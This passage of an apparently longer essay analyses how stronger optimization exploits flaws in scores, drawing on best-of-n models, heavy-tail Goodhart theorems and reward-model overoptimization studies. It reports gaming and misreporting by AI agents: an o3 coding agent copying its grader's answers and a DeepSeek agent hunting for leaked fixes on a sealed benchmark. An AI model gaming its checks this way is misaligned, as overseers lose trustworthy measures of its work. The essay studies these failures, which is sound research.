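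Looking for a shortcut that rarely works can still be worthwhile for an agent, because looking takes little effort. Suppose an honest solution takes 50 commands, and finding the published fix would save 25 of them. A search that takes one command then reduces the average total if it succeeds more than 4% of the time. An agent whose only goal is to finish quickly would search almost every time, even though honest work would usually have earned the same score.

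This explains a brief look better than a long search. On one of Gui's sealed tasks, a DeepSeek agent guessed that it was in a benchmark and searched one place after another for the missing fix before giving up and planning its own solution. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training environments that leak their answers. If so, the agent was repeating a strategy that had worked in training, even though it could not work on a sealed task.

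## How the effect changes with optimization power

Thompson's search for a circuit took about 250,000 measurements, while an o3 coding agent copied its grader's answers in two steps. The number of trials alone therefore doesn't show whether an optimizer will end up using a coupling. A simple model called *best-of-n selection* separates the effect of the number of trials from the effect of the coupling's shape. In this model, an optimizer draws n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. AI developers do this when they generate n answers with a language model and keep the one that another model rates highest.

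### Two couplings of the same average size

Suppose a candidate's score is A + C, as before. The in-domain part A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The coupling C is independent of A and has variance 0.01, so its standard deviation is a tenth of A's.

If C is also normal, A and C contribute to the winner's average score in proportion to their variances. The coupling then supplies 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the gain at every n, so stronger optimization doesn't concentrate on it. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores 3.87 on average, including 0.04 from the coupling. An optimizer that ignored C and kept the highest A would get 3.85, only half a per cent less.

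Now suppose C is 10 for one candidate in 10,000 and 0 for the others. Its variance is still 0.01, but the results are very different.

| Candidates compared | Average gain from the normal coupling | Chance that some candidate has the rare coupling | Average gain from the rare coupling | Winner's average in-domain part, with the rare coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.1 | 2.5 |
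| 1,000 | 0.03 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 63% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | Over 99.99% | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | Practically 100% | 10.0 | 2.5 |

A candidate with the rare coupling nearly always wins, because the best of 10,000 ordinary candidates usually scores only about 3.9. That rare candidate's in-domain part is only average, so the last column drops between 1,000 and 100,000 candidates. With a million candidates, about a hundred have the coupling, and the optimizer can again choose the one with the best A.

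The fall matters if C is an error in the score, because the useful part of the result has then dropped by almost half while the number of candidates rose tenfold. It doesn't matter if the coupling really is worth 10, since the optimizer has then found something better than anything inside the domain.

An intermediate case is a coupling that adds 1 for one candidate in 100, which again has nearly the same variance. With 10,000 candidates, about a quarter of the winners have it, so it is about 25 times as common among winners as among candidates, though most winners still lack it.

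What strong optimization does with a coupling therefore depends on the tail of the coupling's distribution rather than its average size, and small tests reveal little about the tail. Someone who examined 100 candidates would have a 99% chance of missing the rare coupling entirely, and might well conclude that this system was the safer of the two.

### When a coupling is worth half the trials

So far, using the coupling has taken no trials. Suppose instead that finding and controlling it uses half of the trials, but it then adds a guaranteed 0.3 to the score. The optimizer can compare either n ordinary candidates or n/2 candidates that all have the extra 0.3.

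| Trials available | Best score using all trials in the domain | Best score with half the trials plus the coupling | Advantage of the coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.55 | +0.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.34 | +0.10 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.98 | +0.13 |

Halving the number of trials lowers the best result by about 0.38 at n = 10 but only about 0.17 at n = 10,000. Giving up half the trials to exploit the same coupling therefore helps only an optimizer with more than about 35 trials. The loss shrinks as n grows because the best of n normal draws increases only about as fast as √(2 ln n), so each doubling of n adds less than the one before.

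The shift is stronger when the modelling effort is a fixed number of trials. If learning to model the coupling takes 500 trials, that is half of a budget of 1,000 but only a twentieth of a budget of 10,000, where losing those trials makes a difference of only about 0.01. The learned models of the electromagnetic field work this way.

The conclusion fails if the effort needed to model the coupling grows fast enough with the total number of trials, n. Suppose that using the coupling leaves only √n trials for everything else, perhaps because a stronger search keeps reaching states where the old model of the coupling no longer holds. Losing the other trials then lowers the expected best score by 0.97 at n = 100 and by 1.34 at n = 10,000. Using a coupling that adds 0.3 is therefore a net loss in both cases, and the loss grows as the optimizer gets stronger.

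It also fails if in-domain gains do not flatten. If A has an exponential distribution instead of a normal one, halving the trials lowers the best score by about 0.65 at n = 10 and 0.69 at any large n, so using the coupling never gives a net gain. If the tail is even heavier, with a 1/x² chance that A exceeds x, halving the trials lowers the best score by about 29%. In absolute terms that loss grows without limit as n increases, so a strong optimizer does better by staying in the domain.

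Optimization power also doesn't help if the coupling is too noisy to control. Suppose the coupling changes each measurement by a fresh random amount with variance 1. The best of 10,000 candidates then appears to score about 5.4, but half of this is luck that will not recur. The remaining 2.7 is well below the 3.85 that the optimizer would have reached without the coupling.

### Theorems on light and heavy tails

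Researchers have proved general versions of the first comparison in work on *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. They write a candidate's score as its true value plus an error. The error acts like a coupling that the designers left out, because it makes the score depend on something other than what they value.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They model optimization as keeping only candidates that score above a threshold, and they raise the threshold without limit. If the true value and the error are independent, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions.

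- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining candidates also rises without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value eventually returns to where it started.

The second result occurs because, when the error has a heavy tail, a candidate that passes a very high threshold is much more likely to have an enormous error than to be fairly good and have a fairly large error. An enormous error is unrelated to the candidate's true value, so that value is no better than a random draw's, as in the example with the rare coupling.

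Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard, which is to penalize a language model being trained to score well for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models' distributions of answers. For best-of-n selection, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for the better of two answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

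The penalty is unreliable when errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A model that produces such errors in 1% of its answers raises its average score by at least 10, but its divergence is only about 0.15, less than that of picking the better of two answers. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If errors were normally distributed with variance 1, a divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by at most 0.02.

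These proofs show that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how the training proceeds. A strict heavy tail also requires scores without an upper limit, while a language model can write only finitely many answers of a given length. They argue that the effect in practice depends on whether the errors follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to sufficiently large values. The rare coupling of 10 is such a case, because it is bounded but large enough to decide the result over a wide range of n.

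In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how well the score correlates with the goal among the candidates that survive selection. When both the goal and the error are normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. For an error with a hundredth of the goal's variance, they find that the score remains useful until the optimizer keeps fewer than roughly one candidate in 5 × 10²¹.

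If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, the goal first improves as optimization gets stronger, then declines to its unselected average. During this process, the correlation between the score and the goal turns negative. If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates the highest scores. When the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores predict it very well, which corresponds to the domain whose gains do not flatten.

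Based on the bounded case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the measure's correlation with the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 48%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for other cases, including some of their own. In one example where both tails are power laws, the harm begins only when the optimizer keeps about one candidate in four million, but the limit under the rule is one in 256.

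El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The measure includes this coupling but greatly underestimates it. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the measure and the user's real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting that scores highest on the measure gives a satisfaction of 986, when 56,539 was available. The simulation shows that a single misjudged coupling can ruin a choice made with a fairly good measure, though they do not present it as strong evidence about real recommendation systems.

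### When the error depends on the true value

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same features that make an answer bad may also make the score wrong. Kwa and colleagues give a case where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, but optimization still fails. The true value has variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Large scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors. (Their paper gives the limiting true value as 0. It is actually 1, since a slightly better candidate needs a slightly smaller error, but in either case it stops rising.)

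Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and study two settings. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the score still improves the goal without limit, whatever their correlation. In the second, the goal is never negative, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Optimization then drives the goal to zero, its worst possible value.

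In this example, the goal falls faster as the score threshold rises if the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the goal to a quarter for one tail and to a sixteenth for a lighter one. But a high threshold is also harder to reach when the tail is lighter. The two effects cancel, so for a given fraction of candidates kept, the decline is the same for every tail in the family. Keeping one candidate in 1,000 leaves about a thousandth of the goal's original average. Where the errors fall therefore matters more here than exactly how heavy their tail is for predicting how well an optimizer with a given number of trials will do.

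### Experiments that varied the strength of optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then optimize a language model to score well with the reward model. Asking people about every result would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against a small one, and checked the results with the large one.

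The true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the true gain closely followed the curve

R = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

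The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the true score peaked when picking the best of 32 answers, the gain would vanish when picking the best of about 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

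Independent normal errors cannot produce such a curve, because the true value's share of the gain would stay constant, as it did in the example where the coupling supplied 1%. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

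*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported much the same curve for training methods that have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length does not fully explain it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found more abrupt changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They gave agents nine faulty objectives across four simulated environments and varied the agents' capacity. In a traffic simulation, for example, a faulty objective might give the wrong weight to commuting time or measure only part of the road network. With some objectives, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly once their capacity passed a certain point, and the true reward dropped. *Optimization Amplifies* had predicted that strong selection would cause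 sharp shifts of this kind. A smooth curve fitted to results from below such a point would not have predicted the drop.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model were approximately normal. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A model that gave the highest-scoring input found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence comparable to picking the best of 1.7 million answers. These results make the decline that Gao and colleagues found harder to explain, since light tails with independent errors should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on the true value, but they cannot rule out rare, very large errors that their search missed.

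The newest experiments measure how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then took the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true score that each reward model could achieve. This peak rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. For the two larger models, the formula fitted clearly better than the plain logarithm when the comparisons contained no errors.

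The formula implies severe diminishing returns, since 500 times as many comparisons increase √(ln M) by only 40%. It also gives a rule for how hard to optimize. In the model Aouad and colleagues use to derive it, the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the data.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing against a reward model resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information. This is close to the example in which the coupling never dominates, and it is evidence against the view that more optimization always leads to strange results. But they found each peak by checking the true score at every n and choosing the n with the best score, which developers usually cannot do. They also tested only about a million answers in total across 128 questions, so a flaw that occurs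 in one answer in ten million would probably not have appeared.

### Searches that examine few candidates

Other recent theory assumes far stronger optimization than any of these experiments. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an agent knows its environment and chooses, from all possible policies, the one that scores best on a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. An untrained robot falls over, which is useless but harmless, while a supremely capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective might change the world beyond recognition. The paper gives conditions under which almost any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

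Some alignment researchers object that real agents do not search this way. A person planning a holiday thinks of two or three destinations and picks one, rather than searching every conceivable plan for the one that would most impress her, which might exploit a flaw in her judgement. On this view, an agent's values guide which plans it thinks of, and an agent that understood its own weaknesses would avoid plans likely to fool it. The argument from extreme selection would then apply only to a badly designed agent that generates plans to get high ratings.

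A guided search can gain a lot inside the domain while rarely finding an isolated coupling. Suppose a design has 12 independent parts with three options each, giving 531,441 possible designs. Searching part by part finds the best design in 36 trials. If one design in 10,000 also has a coupling that can't be predicted from the individual parts, about 53 designs have it, but there is only about a 0.4% chance that the 36 trials include one of them. A search by independent draws would need hundreds of thousands of trials to do as well in the domain, and would almost certainly try designs with the coupling along the way. Counting the designs that a guided search in effect rules out therefore exaggerates its chance of finding rare couplings.

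This protection disappears if small improvements lead towards the coupling, as they did for Thompson's evolved circuit. It also doesn't help against exposure. In the thin-walled columns, ordinary savings of metal were enough to bring about the interaction between bending and rippling.

A short list of plans is also only as safe as the process that produced it. A language model may consider just three plans, but its training has already favoured some kinds of plan over others, over many attempts. If one plan in ten uses a coupling because such plans scored well in training, a list of three will include at least one 27% of the time. The agents that searched sealed projects for leaked fixes seem to have learned in this way what to try. Whether selection was strong then depends on the training rather than the final choice, and the training score may have had the same flaw.

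The objection weakens the inference that a powerful agent will take the best of everything. Best-of-n selection with language models also stays close to the original model, according to Gao and colleagues. Reinforcement learning moved much further from it, as measured by KL divergence, but reached a higher true score before declining. A larger divergence therefore need not mean more damage, and no single number measures how dangerous an optimizer's search is.

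### Whether the optimizer has to be stronger than people

Researchers also disagree about how strong an optimizer must be before the neglected couplings matter. Some accept the argument only for a superintelligence, because people mostly keep each other in check. Others reply that securing software against clever people already requires the same kind of care, and that the main difference with a superintelligence is how much harm a failure would do. Human researchers have repeatedly succeeded with Rowhammer attacks, which supports the first part of this reply.

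In the model of independent draws, the relevant threshold is the strength of the searches that produced people's experience of the system, not human ability. Suppose people have examined 10,000 candidates without encountering a particular coupling. At the usual 95% confidence, the coupling could still occur in up to about three candidates in 10,000. Another search of 100 candidates would then have at most a 3% chance of encountering it, but another search of 10,000 could have a chance as high as 95%. A good record is therefore reassuring only about optimizers much weaker than the ones that established it.

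The new optimizer doesn't need to be intelligent either. Even long experience with circuits designed by engineers would not have helped anyone predict what Thompson's genetic algorithm would find.

Sceptics also expect that the AI systems people use will not look like a single agent pursuing one objective. That would matter if using a coupling took more trials than any one system had, but it matters less if each system can find the coupling by chance. If a thousand separate systems compare 100 candidates each, and one candidate in 10,000 has the rare coupling, about ten of the systems will find it. The other 990 are unaffected if the coupling only spoils the result of the system that finds it, but if it lets a system damage something they all share, the harm is as bad as if all thousand had found it.
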